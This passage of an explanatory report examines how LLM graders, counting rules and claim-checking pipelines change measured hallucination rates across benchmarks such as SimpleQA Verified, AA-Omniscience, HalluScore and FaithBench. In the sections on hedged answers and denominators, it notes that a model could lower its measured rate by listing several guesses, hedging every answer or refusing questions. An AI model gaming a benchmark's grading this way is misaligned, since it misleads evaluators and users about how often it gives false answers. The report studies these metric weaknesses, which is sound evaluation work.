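| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 24.00% | 17.25% | 24.00% | 2.75% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.26 | 20.25% | 59.00% | 44.25% | 19.50% |

As graders, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B agree with people about equally well, but switching from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-3-70B lowers the measured error rate of all nine tested models by between 2.5 and 6 percentage points. The relative difference is largest for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model tested. It marks 10% of its own answers incorrect, over a third more than the 7.25% that Llama-3-70B marks incorrect.

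Thakur and colleagues write that scores from the best graders differ from human scores by up to 5 points. Their full results contain two larger gaps, both for Llama-2-13B chat. Llama-3-70B understates this model's error rate by 7.5 points, and Llama-3.1-70B understates it by 8.25. The human marker found more errors in Llama-2-13B chat's answers than in Mistral-7B chat's, but Llama-3.1-70B found fewer. Thakur and colleagues don't explain the gaps, but Llama-2-13B chat probably surrounded its answers with other text, which would have made them harder to grade. Only one of its 400 answers matched a reference exactly, compared with 24% of the answers from Llama-2-7B chat.

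Small graders were usually too lenient. Llama-3-8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but on average it understated the error rate by 13 points. By the formula above, in more than four-fifths of the disagreements it must have passed an answer that the human failed. To estimate this tendency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a grader applies the human criterion to some answers and guesses on the rest. By this estimate, 90% of Llama-3-70B's guesses were "correct", compared with 69% for GPT-4 Turbo. JudgeLM-7B, which was trained specifically for grading, was an exception at 19%.

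Incomplete answers caused much of the disagreement between the grader models and the human markers, as they did in the study by Calderon and colleagues. For example, one question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and an answer that gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers was underspecified. In a sample of answers from Llama-2-7B base, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the errors that named a wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of the underspecified answers. Llama-3-70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%. The human markers had a written rule that underspecified answers are incorrect, but the main grading prompt didn't include it. Longer prompts with the full guidelines only slightly improved the best graders' agreement with the human markers, and they made most of the weaker graders worse.

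A lenient grader can still rank models well if it is lenient to all of them. Mistral-7B understated every tested model's error rate, by 4.75 to 18.25 points, but its ranking correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. The rule that passes any answer containing the reference answer reached 0.99. These graders are good enough to show which of several models makes fewer errors, if the models aren't too close in error rate, but not to measure the error rate itself.

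All these graders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes on trivia. But newer graders can still produce very different rates when the prompt is ambiguous, as the 45-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on Mistral-7B's answers showed.

### Running the same grader again

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a grader can give different verdicts on the same answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable next word.

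In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three graders three times each with identical prompts and settings. One of their tasks, SummaC, is close to hallucination grading because the grader decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. They measured each grader's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Qwen3-32B scored 0.79, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 0.63, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.33.

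The graders were less consistent on MT-Bench, where they chose the better of two chatbot conversations. Alpha ranged from 0.27 for Llama to 0.56 for Qwen, and Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. In a third task, SummEval, the graders scored several aspects of a summary separately. Qwen and the DeepSeek model were fairly consistent on factual consistency and coherence, but all three graders were inconsistent on fluency, which is a matter of style.

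In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and choose the better one or declare a tie. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict on the same question. On one reasoning question the figure was 56%, which is possible because, with three options, the most common verdict can make up less than half of the total.

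That 13.6% is a poor guide to hallucination grading. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good responses, which the graders scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so many choices were nearly arbitrary. On knowledge questions, fewer than 5% of verdicts differed from the majority, but there were only three such questions, and there too the graders judged which response was better, not whether a response was true. The order of the two responses also varied between runs, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever response came first.

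The same study shows that changing the grader matters much more when graders judge quality. The two graders' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions (76%), far below the 98.2% that Calderon and colleagues found on short factual answers.

Even short factual answers can get inconsistent grades if they are borderline. To find such cases, Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times with SimpleQA's original prompt at a temperature of 2.0, a very high setting that exaggerates any uncertainty. They then read the responses with the most inconsistent grades. One correctly named a governor of Assam but added dates for his term. Another gave 180 as the number of stars an astronomer could classify in an hour, when the reference answer was 200. Others avoided answering or said that the information was hard to find, and the grader did not consistently count them as attempts.

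### Why random errors can shift the rate

Random grading mistakes can push the average rate up or down as well as add noise, because each one is a false positive or a false negative. Averaging many runs therefore may not give the true rate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and a grader gets each answer wrong at random 5% of the time. The measured rate will average 14% instead of 10%. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.7 points, much smaller than the 4-point shift, so nearly all runs would give a rate between 12.5% and 15.5%. Someone who repeated the evaluation would get similar figures each time and might trust them, although all of them would be too high.

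The measured rate falls instead if the grader is inconsistent only on hallucinated answers. A grader that never flags a sound answer but passes each hallucinated one in a fifth of its runs would give an average rate of 8% when the true rate is 10%.

Taking a majority vote on each answer works better than averaging the rates. With three runs and a 5% chance of error in each, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the measured rate in the first example falls from 14% to 10.6%. This assumes errors in different runs are independent. If the grader is more likely than not to misjudge an answer, voting makes the wrong verdict even more likely.

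Haldar and Hockenmaier measured balanced accuracy on SummaC, which is the average of the share of insconsistent summaries that the grader flags and the share of consistent ones that it passes. A majority vote over three runs scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than the average single run. Yagubyan found that a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time and that it took 11 runs to reach 95%. Yagubyan's figures measure how quickly the verdict settles, not whether it is correct.

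Turning off the randomness makes a grader more repeatable but not more accurate. On SummaC, balanced accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower without random sampling than in the average single run with it. These differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, although Haldar and Hockenmaier see them as a loss of performance. In Yagubyan's tests, setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to small calculation differences on the provider's servers, although the order of the responses could also have contributed.

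### Different default graders and changes over time

Two SimpleQA scores may come from different graders even when both evaluators used standard software. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* documents two versions of the benchmark in one open-source library. By default, the original version grades with GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.5, while the newer SimpleQA Verified uses GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1.0. Users can change the grader in either version with one setting, and the documentation's example switches to a Claude model.

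The library specifies the GPT-4.1 grader by its release date, 14 April 2025, but gives no date for GPT-4o. The results table in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's collection of benchmark code, lists three versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. An undated name can refer to different versions at different times, so the grader could change without any change to the evaluator's code.

Other sources do not name the grader model. EvalScope's *SimpleQA* documentation specifies a language-model judge but no default model. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own tests on SimpleQA Verified. Its description of the benchmark says that the grading prompt comes from Google but refers only to "a grader model". OpenAI still hosts the SimpleQA code but stopped adding new models to its simple-evals results in July 2025, so SimpleQA scores for later models have to come from other sources.

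Inspect Evals checked its version of SimpleQA Verified by testing GPT-5-nano in September 2025. The model attempted 42.2% of the questions, the same as the published figure, and got 10.8% of all questions right, compared with 10.2% in the published results. It got 74.4% of its attempted questions wrong, compared with 75.8% in the published results. The close match is reassuring, but GPT-5-nano wrote new answers for the test, so the comparison can't separate the grader's effect from random variation in the model's answers.

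Benchmark authors also replace graders on purpose. Cheng and colleagues introduced new graders in the second version of FACTS Grounding and describe them as significantly improved. If the graders are better, the new scores are more accurate, but a model's score could change between versions even if its answers stayed the same.

Companies can also withdraw grading tools. OpenAI is phasing out a service that lets developers set up and run graders on its platform, so its users will have to move their grading elsewhere. If a company withdraws the grader model itself, nobody can repeat the original grading or extend it to new models. An evaluator who has kept the tested models' answers can prepare for this by grading them with both the old and the new grader while both are available. The difference between the two rates is the effect of changing the grader on those answers. It may not apply to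 later models, since a grader's errors can differ from one tested model to another, as Llama-3.1-70B's did in the trivia study.

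## How are hedged, partial and refused answers counted?

A model may give the right answer with a caveat, answer only part of the question, or say that it doesn't know. Benchmarks have different rules for which of these responses count as hallucinations, so two graders can interpret every answer the same way and still report different hallucination rates.

### One set of answers, four rates

Suppose a model responds to 100 questions. It gets 50 right and confidently gives 24 wrong answers. Another eight answers are wrong but hedged, such as "I think it was Brisbane, but I'm not sure". Six are partial, and the remaining 12 responses are abstentions. The table applies four rules to these responses:

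| Rule | Hallucinations | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse hedged and partial answers | 24 | 100 questions | 24% |
| Count both as wrong | 38 | 100 questions | 38% |
| Count both as wrong and leave out abstentions | 38 | 88 attempts | 43% |
| AA-Omniscience's formula | 32 | 50 responses that weren't correct | 64% |

The grader makes no mistakes in this example, so the whole 40-point spread comes from the counting rules. The 24% figure is close to what HalluScore's rules would give. The 38% and 43% figures correspond to the two ways of turning SimpleQA's grades into a rate, if the grader marks all six partial answers incorrect. AA-Omniscience counts the eight hedged answers as wrong but not the six partial ones, and it leaves the correct answers out of the denominator.

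### Which hedged answers count as wrong

In SimpleQA Verified, the grade depends on whether the response commits to an answer. The grading prompt of Haas and colleagues illustrates this with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. It marks "Malia and Sasha" correct even if the response adds that it "would have to double check". It marks "It's possible you may mean Betsy and Olivia" incorrect, because a hedge doesn't excuse a wrong answer. If a response offers three possible pairs of names and says it isn't sure which is right, the grader marks it not attempted, even though one of the pairs is correct.

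Haas and colleagues wrote the rule about lists so that a model couldn't gain credit by giving several guesses. As worded, though, the rule also seems to cover lists that contain only wrong names, so a model could avoid some incorrect grades, and lower its measured hallucination rate, by offering two candidates instead of one.

The prompt is more lenient with hedged numbers than with hedged names. For a paper with about 120,000 citations, it marks "100k" incorrect but "around 100k" not attempted, on the grounds that the vaguer answer neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. A wrong name is still marked incorrect if the answer includes "I think".

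*HalluScore*, a benchmark of 827 questions in Arabic, has the opposite rule for hedged wrong answers. Its human annotators follow guidelines that define a hallucination as an unsupported claim presented as fact. If a model gives a wrong answer while expressing doubt, they record an error but not a hallucination, so they would not count "Betsy and Olivia" as a hallucination. However, a response that says "many people believe" does count as one, perhaps because this wording presents the claim as common knowledge instead of expressing the model's own doubt.

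*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its grading prompt marks a response as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know, even if the model goes on to name candidates. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the model is asked who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. It says it is not aware of who did, but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The response gets no credit, even though Ginet is the reference answer.

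The prompt has no separate rule for a single hedged guess. "I think it was Goldman" contradicts the reference, so a grader would presumably mark it incorrect. The 64% in the table is based on that assumption. If all eight hedged answers had begun with "I don't know, but it could be", the rate would have been 24 out of 50, or 48%.

### The answers that confused SimpleQA's grader

Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times, found four recurring patterns among the responses with inconsistent grades, and revised SimpleQA's original prompt to address them. For two of the patterns, correct answers with extra information and approximate answers to numerical questions, the grades varied between correct and incorrect.

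In the other two, the grader was inconsistent about whether the model had attempted the question. When asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, the model said it had found no such player and suggested that his name might be slightly different. When asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, it said that the show never gives a precise number, while the reference answer is seven.

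The *Severance* response is hard to grade under any rule. It looks like an abstention because it gives no number, but it also makes a specific claim about the show, which is false if the reference is right. Haas and colleagues want graders to treat evasive responses like this as not attempted, so they added more examples of them to the prompt. The same prompt marks "Barack Obama does not have any children" as incorrect, so a grader has to distinguish denying that an answer exists from denying that the show reveals it.

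Haas and colleagues also told the grader to judge only the part of a response that directly answers the question. Extra information no longer matters unless it contradicts the reference. Under this rule, "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" is a correct answer to the River Yarra question, because the reference contains nothing about states. SimpleQA Verified is more lenient about added details than either criterion that Valjakka and colleagues compared. The revisions lengthened the prompt from 963 words to 1,124. They don't report how many grades the new wording changed.

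The effect of the numerical rules is easier to measure. The original prompt required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. Haas and colleagues dropped this rule when they added acceptable ranges to the reference answers. Counts of up to 50 must still be exact. Quantities from 51 to 10,000 generally get a margin of about 1% either way, and larger ones about 5%. Of the 201 numerical reference answers, 96 fell into the two categories with a margin. The astronomer's 180 stars an hour, from the previous section, would presumably still be marked wrong, since the reference answer is 200 and the accepted range would be about 198 to 202.

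This is the change, described in the first section, that raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary score from 56.5% to 58.4%. The score, called F1, is a harmonic mean that simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts about 99% of the questions, so a rise of 1.9 points means about 20 of the 1,073 answers went from incorrect to correct. This lowered its hallucination rate on the question set by nearly two points.

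### Incomplete answers and partly false ones

SimpleQA Verified has no label for partial answers. If a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and answers only "Malia", the grader marks the response incorrect. If the model also says it isn't sure of the other child's name, the grader marks the response not attempted. Only the first response raises the hallucination rate, although both give the same name.

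AA-Omniscience has a partial label for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but "not at the correct level of detail". For example, if the reference gives the heating value of a fuel as 24.8, an answer of 25 is partial. Other examples in the grading prompt are harder to reconcile with this definition. The prompt marks "1.5" incorrect when the reference is version 1.5.0 of a software package, although it describes the answer as correct but incomplete. It marks a profit of 28.1 million as partial when the reference is 28, because the answer has too much detail, but marks 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million.

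Different graders may settle such conflicts differently. In the example of 100 answers, a grader that marked the six partial answers incorrect would raise AA-Omniscience's rate from 64% to 76%. Jackson and colleagues graded with a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose it because its grades matched human grading better than those of GPT-5 and two other models, but they don't give the figures.

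An answer can also be complete but partly false. HalluScore passes such an answer if its main point is right. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule and the stricter one used for HalluTruthQA, another Arabic dataset. HalluTruthQA's annotators judge the whole response and label it a hallucination if it contains even one wrong date, quotation or citation. A quarter of the dataset's questions concern Islamic knowledge, where a correct ruling with the wrong verse number or source can mislead the reader. Annotators agreed closely within each dataset, so the difference in labels comes mainly from the rules.

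Alansari and colleagues combined the two datasets in a competition for hallucination detectors. Their published counts imply that about a third of the training labels followed the strict rule, while all the test labels followed HalluScore's lenient one. A detector that had learned to flag any false detail would have lost marks for doing so in the test.

In HalluScore's results, about 4% of Grok 4's responses, 3% of Claude Opus 4's and 1% of GPT-5's had a correct main answer but a false detail. (The paper prints these figures as 0.04%, 0.03% and 0.01%, but one answer out of 827 is 0.12%, so they must be proportions.) A stricter rule that counted these responses as factual hallucinations would raise Claude Opus 4's rate from 33% to about 36%. The effect is probably small because the prompt asked for brief answers, which leave less room for false details. Claude Opus 4 averaged 25 words and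 GPT-5 averaged eight.

### Leaving correct answers out of the denominator

AA-Omniscience defines its hallucination rate as:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The formula measures the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Multiplying this rate by one minus the model's accuracy gives the share of all questions it answered incorrectly. When the benchmark launched, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, so they answered about 39% and 49% of all questions incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly.

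The formula can also be applied to the SimpleQA Verified results that Haas and colleagues published. That benchmark has no partial label, so every response that isn't correct is either incorrect or not attempted. The last three columns of the table divide the same number of wrong answers by three different totals:

| Tested model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of responses that weren't correct |
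|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 46.2% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 45.9% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 57.2% | 27.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correct answers and the lowest error rate when it attempted a question, but it ranks last by AA-Omniscience's formula because it almost never admitted to not knowing. GPT-5 Mini was wrong in more than half of its attempts but scores far better because it declined to answer most of the questions. The formula is a reasonable measure of how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but a poor measure of how often a user will receive a false answer, which also depends on how much the model knows.

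A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The model in the example of 100 answers would score 50 − 32 = 18. A model that refused every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch. Every real model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

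Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), released in October, keeps the formula but removes "saturated" questions, presumably those that most current models get right. Most models' net scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions. The hallucination rate should be less affected, because its formula doesn't include correct answers. If 20 of the 50 correctly answered questions in the example were removed, the AA-Omniscience rate would stay at 64%. The net score would drop from 18 to −2.5, and the rate that counts both hedged and partial answers as wrong would rise from 38% to 47.5%.

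Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% but has the highest net score, at 54. Artificial Analysis doesn't name the grader in its description of version 1.1.

### When the grader can't decide

Some graders can return a verdict of "ambiguous", and the evaluator must then decide how to count it. *The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines how such decisions affect results on TruthfulQA. Five models each answered 790 questions, for a total of 3,950 responses. The study considers three kinds of response that benchmarks handle differently: admissions of ignorance, refusals on policy grounds and responses the grader found ambiguous. The overall hallucination rate ranged from 8.9% to 31.3%, depending on the scoring rule.

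Ambiguous responses made up 22.4% of the total, which is the difference between the low figure of 8.9% and the high figure of 31.3%. The low figure therefore counts all of them as acceptable, and the high figure counts them all as hallucinations.

Three people then labelled 100 of the ambiguous responses and judged 77% of them to be hallucinations. Applying that share to all the ambiguous responses gives an overall rate of 26.1%, which the preprint calls the ground truth. That description is too strong, because a sample of 100 leaves a margin of about eight points either way on the 77%, which alone puts the overall rate between roughly 24% and 28%. The calculation also assumes that the grader's clear verdicts were all correct, but the human check covered only ambiguous responses. The human labels are still good evidence against treating ambiguous responses as acceptable by default.

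The scoring rule affects some models more than others. The first grader rated 34% of Llama 70B's responses ambiguous, compared with 12.5% of Claude Sonnet's. Across all models, it rated 22.4% of responses ambiguous, while a second grader, Claude, rated 13.7% ambiguous. Two graders and three scoring rules gave six hallucination rates for each model. GPT-4o's ranged from 7.2% to 27.8% and Llama 70B's from 9.8% to 43.8%, and the ranking of the models changed five times across the six combinations. Using a grader that seldom answers "ambiguous" would narrow these ranges, but that grader might be guessing on the difficult responses.

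### Claiming to know a little about an invented species

Declining is the only right response to a question about something that doesn't exist. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany (HZI) asked 57 models about 200 made-up Latin species names. Each model either declined or claimed limited, intermediate or extensive knowledge of the species. According to HZI's *Score Calculation*, the best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge for at most 0.5% of the names, and the weakest for about 65%. When "limited" also counts as a hallucination, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%.

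The strict rule hardly affects the best models but makes a large difference for weak ones. It is easy to defend here because nobody can know even a little about an invented species. But a model that claims limited knowledge has given some warning. The label is also the model's own description of what it knows, so it doesn't show how many false statements the model would make if asked to continue.

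HZI is a compromise that awards three points for declining, two for claiming "limited" knowledge, one for "intermediate" and none for "extensive", then averages the points. This gives credit for caution, but models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that always claims limited knowledge scores 2.0, as does one that declines two-thirds of the time and claims extensive knowledge for the rest.

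### Do graders penalise doubt by themselves?

A grader could mark down hedged answers even if its prompt doesn't tell it to. Tests with an earlier benchmark, EMBER, found that graders do this even when the answer is correct. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 5,120 short answers and found almost no such effect. They used 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question they wrote a correct and an incorrect answer, each with a plain version and a hedged version that began with words such as "I think" or "probably".

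When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers one at a time against a reference, it accepted 99.84% of the correct plain answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. The accuracy figures also imply that it rejected all but four of the 1,280 hedged wrong answers. This grader therefore behaves much as SimpleQA Verified's rule requires when it is prompted to judge only correctness. An evaluator who wanted HalluScore's rule would have to state it in the prompt.

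A pilot study with 80 answers had suggested the opposite. In it, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of the correct plain answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik traced at least part of that gap to unnatural Hindi sentences that the grader could have misread, and the gap disappeared when they rewrote the templates and used more questions. They tested only one grader on one-sentence answers, so their result doesn't show whether other graders penalize hedging in longer answers.

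When GPT-4o-mini compared a hedged and an unhedged answer that were both correct, it chose the unhedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons and called the other four ties. Correctness still mattered more than tone, as it chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one in only two of 1,280 comparisons. Most hallucination benchmarks grade answers one at a time, so this preference for confidence would mainly affect leaderboards that rank models by comparing pairs of responses.

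### Telling the tested model whether to guess

The number of abstentions also depends on what the tested model is told. AA-Omniscience instructs the model to be clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has instead encouraged guessing in its own runs of SimpleQA Verified. It adds to every question an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's single best guess.

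Epoch AI made the change because models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI reports only the share of questions answered correctly, so a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer, and the score of a model that often declines can understate how many questions it could answer correctly. Epoch AI tried nine wordings of the instruction on 12 models before choosing one. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. It withdrew the scores it had measured without the instruction.

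This change didn't involve the grader or its prompt, but it could affect a hallucination rate more than any grading rule. When Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, it could have answered at most 18% of them incorrectly. With almost no refusals, nearly every question it can't answer becomes a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience's formula would then give nearly 100% for every model, however much it knew. A rate calculated from Epoch AI's new runs would measure what models don't know, but not whether they admit it when they are free to.

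### Should the rule be lenient or strict?

Leniency towards hedged answers makes sense if the harm of a hallucination comes from false confidence. A reader who sees "I'm not sure, but I think it was Brisbane" has a reason to check. If the benchmark treats that answer the same as a confident "Brisbane", a developer who wants a better score has no reason to train the model to express doubt. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that counting only correct answers encourages models to guess rather than abstain, because a guess can gain a point but never lose one.

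HalluScore's rule doesn't penalize hedging, so a model could bring its hallucination rate close to zero by adding "I'm not certain" to every answer, without becoming any more accurate. Readers would soon learn to ignore the warning. A lenient rule also requires the grader to judge how much doubt a sentence expresses, which is harder than comparing a name with a reference. SimpleQA's original grader already had trouble with refusals and evasive replies.

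How to count partly false answers depends more on how people will use them. Someone who only wants to know which city the Yarra flows through loses little if the model names the right city but the wrong state. In a legal or religious answer, the reader may rely on the citation itself, which favours HalluTruthQA's rule.

Comparing the error rates of a model's hedged and unhedged answers shows whether its hedges deserve credit. In the example of 100 answers, eight of the wrong answers were hedged. If four of the 50 correct answers were also hedged, then, leaving partial answers aside, two-thirds of the hedged answers would be wrong, compared with about a third of the unhedged ones, and the hedges would be a useful warning. If 17 of the correct answers were hedged, only 32% of the hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 42% of the unhedged ones, and the hedges would mislead a reader who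 trusted unhedged answers more. This comparison requires the grader to record hedging and correctness separately, and none of the grading prompts described here includes that instruction.

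## What changes when the grader must check claims against documents or the web?

A request to summarise a contract or explain a medical guideline has no short reference answer, so the grader has to check the response against a document or the web. This takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can change the measured hallucination rate.

### From a response to a list of verdicts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing report released with the model, includes the prompts for one such process. First, OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims in a response. In the prompt's example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017. Each claim must make sense by itself, and o3 must leave out fiction and statements irrelevant to the question. Next, o3 receives the claims in groups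 of ten, searches the web up to three times for each claim and marks it true, false or unsure.

Suppose a response makes 20 claims and two of them are false, a rate of 10% per claim. The table shows how one change at each step would affect that rate:

| What happens | Claims flagged | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step works | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| The extractor misses one false claim | 1 | 19 | 5.3% |
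| The extractor splits five true claims in two | 2 | 25 | 8% |
| The extractor leaves out four true claims as irrelevant | 2 | 16 | 12.5% |
| The search misses the evidence for one true claim | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| The grader misreads the evidence and passes one false claim | 1 | 20 | 5% |

A sentence has no fixed number of claims, so graders can split it differently without making a mistake. OpenAI's example lists Obama's being the 44th president and his dates in office as separate claims, but another grader could reasonably treat them as one. Two graders can therefore agree on every fact and still produce different hallucination rates.

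When the extractor rewrites a claim to stand alone, it can introduce an error that wasn't in the response. To guard against this, OpenAI shows o3 the original response again in the second step and tells it to ignore errors that appear only in the rewritten claim. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card whether claims marked "unsure" stay in the denominator.

FActScore, a 2023 benchmark that asks for biographies, and SAFE, a 2024 grader that searches the web, helped make claim-by-claim checking the usual method for long answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE works. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query, five times in all. It then decides whether the results support the claim. The search tool returns only short snippets of web pages, so SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported when the supporting passage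 is in a table or footnote. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look true.

### Why longer answers fail more often

Under a rule like FACTS Grounding's, which fails a response for one unsupported claim, a small error rate per claim can become a large error rate per response. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, all of them true, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims pass is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The grader therefore flags about 33% of flawless answers at least once. For n true claims and a false positive rate of f per claim:

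share of flawless answers flagged = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At the same 2% error rate, the grader would flag about 10% of fully correct answers with five claims and 64% of those with 50. To flag fewer than 5% of fully correct answers with 20 claims, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.26% of true claims.

In practice, a grader's errors tend to cluster. If its search misses a page that supports several claims in an answer, it may flag all of them, so the false flags fall in fewer answers. In the example with 20 claims, a grader that wrongly flags 2% of claims makes an average of 0.4 false flags per answer. It would flag 40% of flawless answers if every false flag fell in a different answer, but only 2% if all the claims in an answer passed or failed together.

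Converting a rate per claim into a rate per answer therefore requires knowing how many claims each answer makes and how the errors cluster. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 card, gives both kinds of rate for four models:

| Tested model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
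| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o by the first measure and slightly less accurate by the second. The measures also differ in severity, since the first includes minor errors and the second doesn't. o3 made about 8.8 claims per response. If its errors were independent, about 70% of its responses would contain at least one, over three times the share with a major error. Many of the errors must therefore have been minor, or several must have fallen in the same response.

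The two measures diverge even more in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Compared with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. (The 23% probably means that the error rate per claim fell by 23%. Otherwise, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims could have been correct.)

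A modest increase in length can produce this result. If a model makes eight claims per response and gets 10% of them wrong independently, 57% of its responses contain an error. If a newer model gets 7.7% wrong but makes ten claims, 55% of its responses contain an error. Someone who reads whole responses would barely notice the improvement, although the newer model supplies more correct information.

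### Checking summaries with a small classifier

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection software, has published a leaderboard since 2023 that ranks models by reference faithfulness, or how faithfully they summarise articles. The grader is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a classifier trained to detect hallucinations. It scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara leaves out articles that the tested model declines to summarise.

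HHEM is far smaller than a typical language-model grader. The open version that Vectara used for the original leaderboard has 110 million parameters. It doesn't split the summary into claims, so the leaderboard's rate is the share of summaries flagged as hallucinated.

Researchers at Vectara and elsewhere built FaithBench to test how well such detectors work on difficult cases. They took 75 of the leaderboard's articles on which detectors often disagreed, and people annotated ten models' summaries of each. Annotators labeled a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or was unsupported, "benign" if it wasn't in the article but world knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if the case was unclear.

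Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors against these labels in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to answer from.) They left out the benign and questionable cases and measured balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%. HHEM scored 52.6%. o3-mini, the best of the language-model graders given no annotated examples, scored 68.8%.

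These scores probably understate how well the detectors do on ordinary summaries, because FaithBench includes only difficult articles. HHEM was at a particular disadvantage because its disagreements with other detectors helped determine which articles to include. On three older collections of summaries, it scored between 64% and 77%.

Giving HHEM one claim at a time raised its FaithBench score to 66.7%. GPT-4o did not improve with the same approach, scoring 65.3% claim by claim and 65.9% on whole summaries with the better of two prompts. Splitting a summary into claims may help a small classifier by giving it less text to assess at once, but a large model can already find the relevant parts.

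Even with human labels alone, the hallucination rate depends on which categories count. People labelled 396 of the 750 summaries as unwanted, 67 as questionable and 84 as benign, and found no hallucination in the other 203. The rate is 53% if only the unwanted cases count, 62% if the questionable ones are included, and 73% if the benign ones are too.

### Showing the grader annotated summaries

Tamber and colleagues also built a grader called FaithJudge. To assess a summary, it gives a language model other summaries of the same article, with the passages that people marked as hallucinated and the labels they chose. In the FaithBench test, the model received nine summaries of an article and graded the tenth. With o3-mini as the model, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%.

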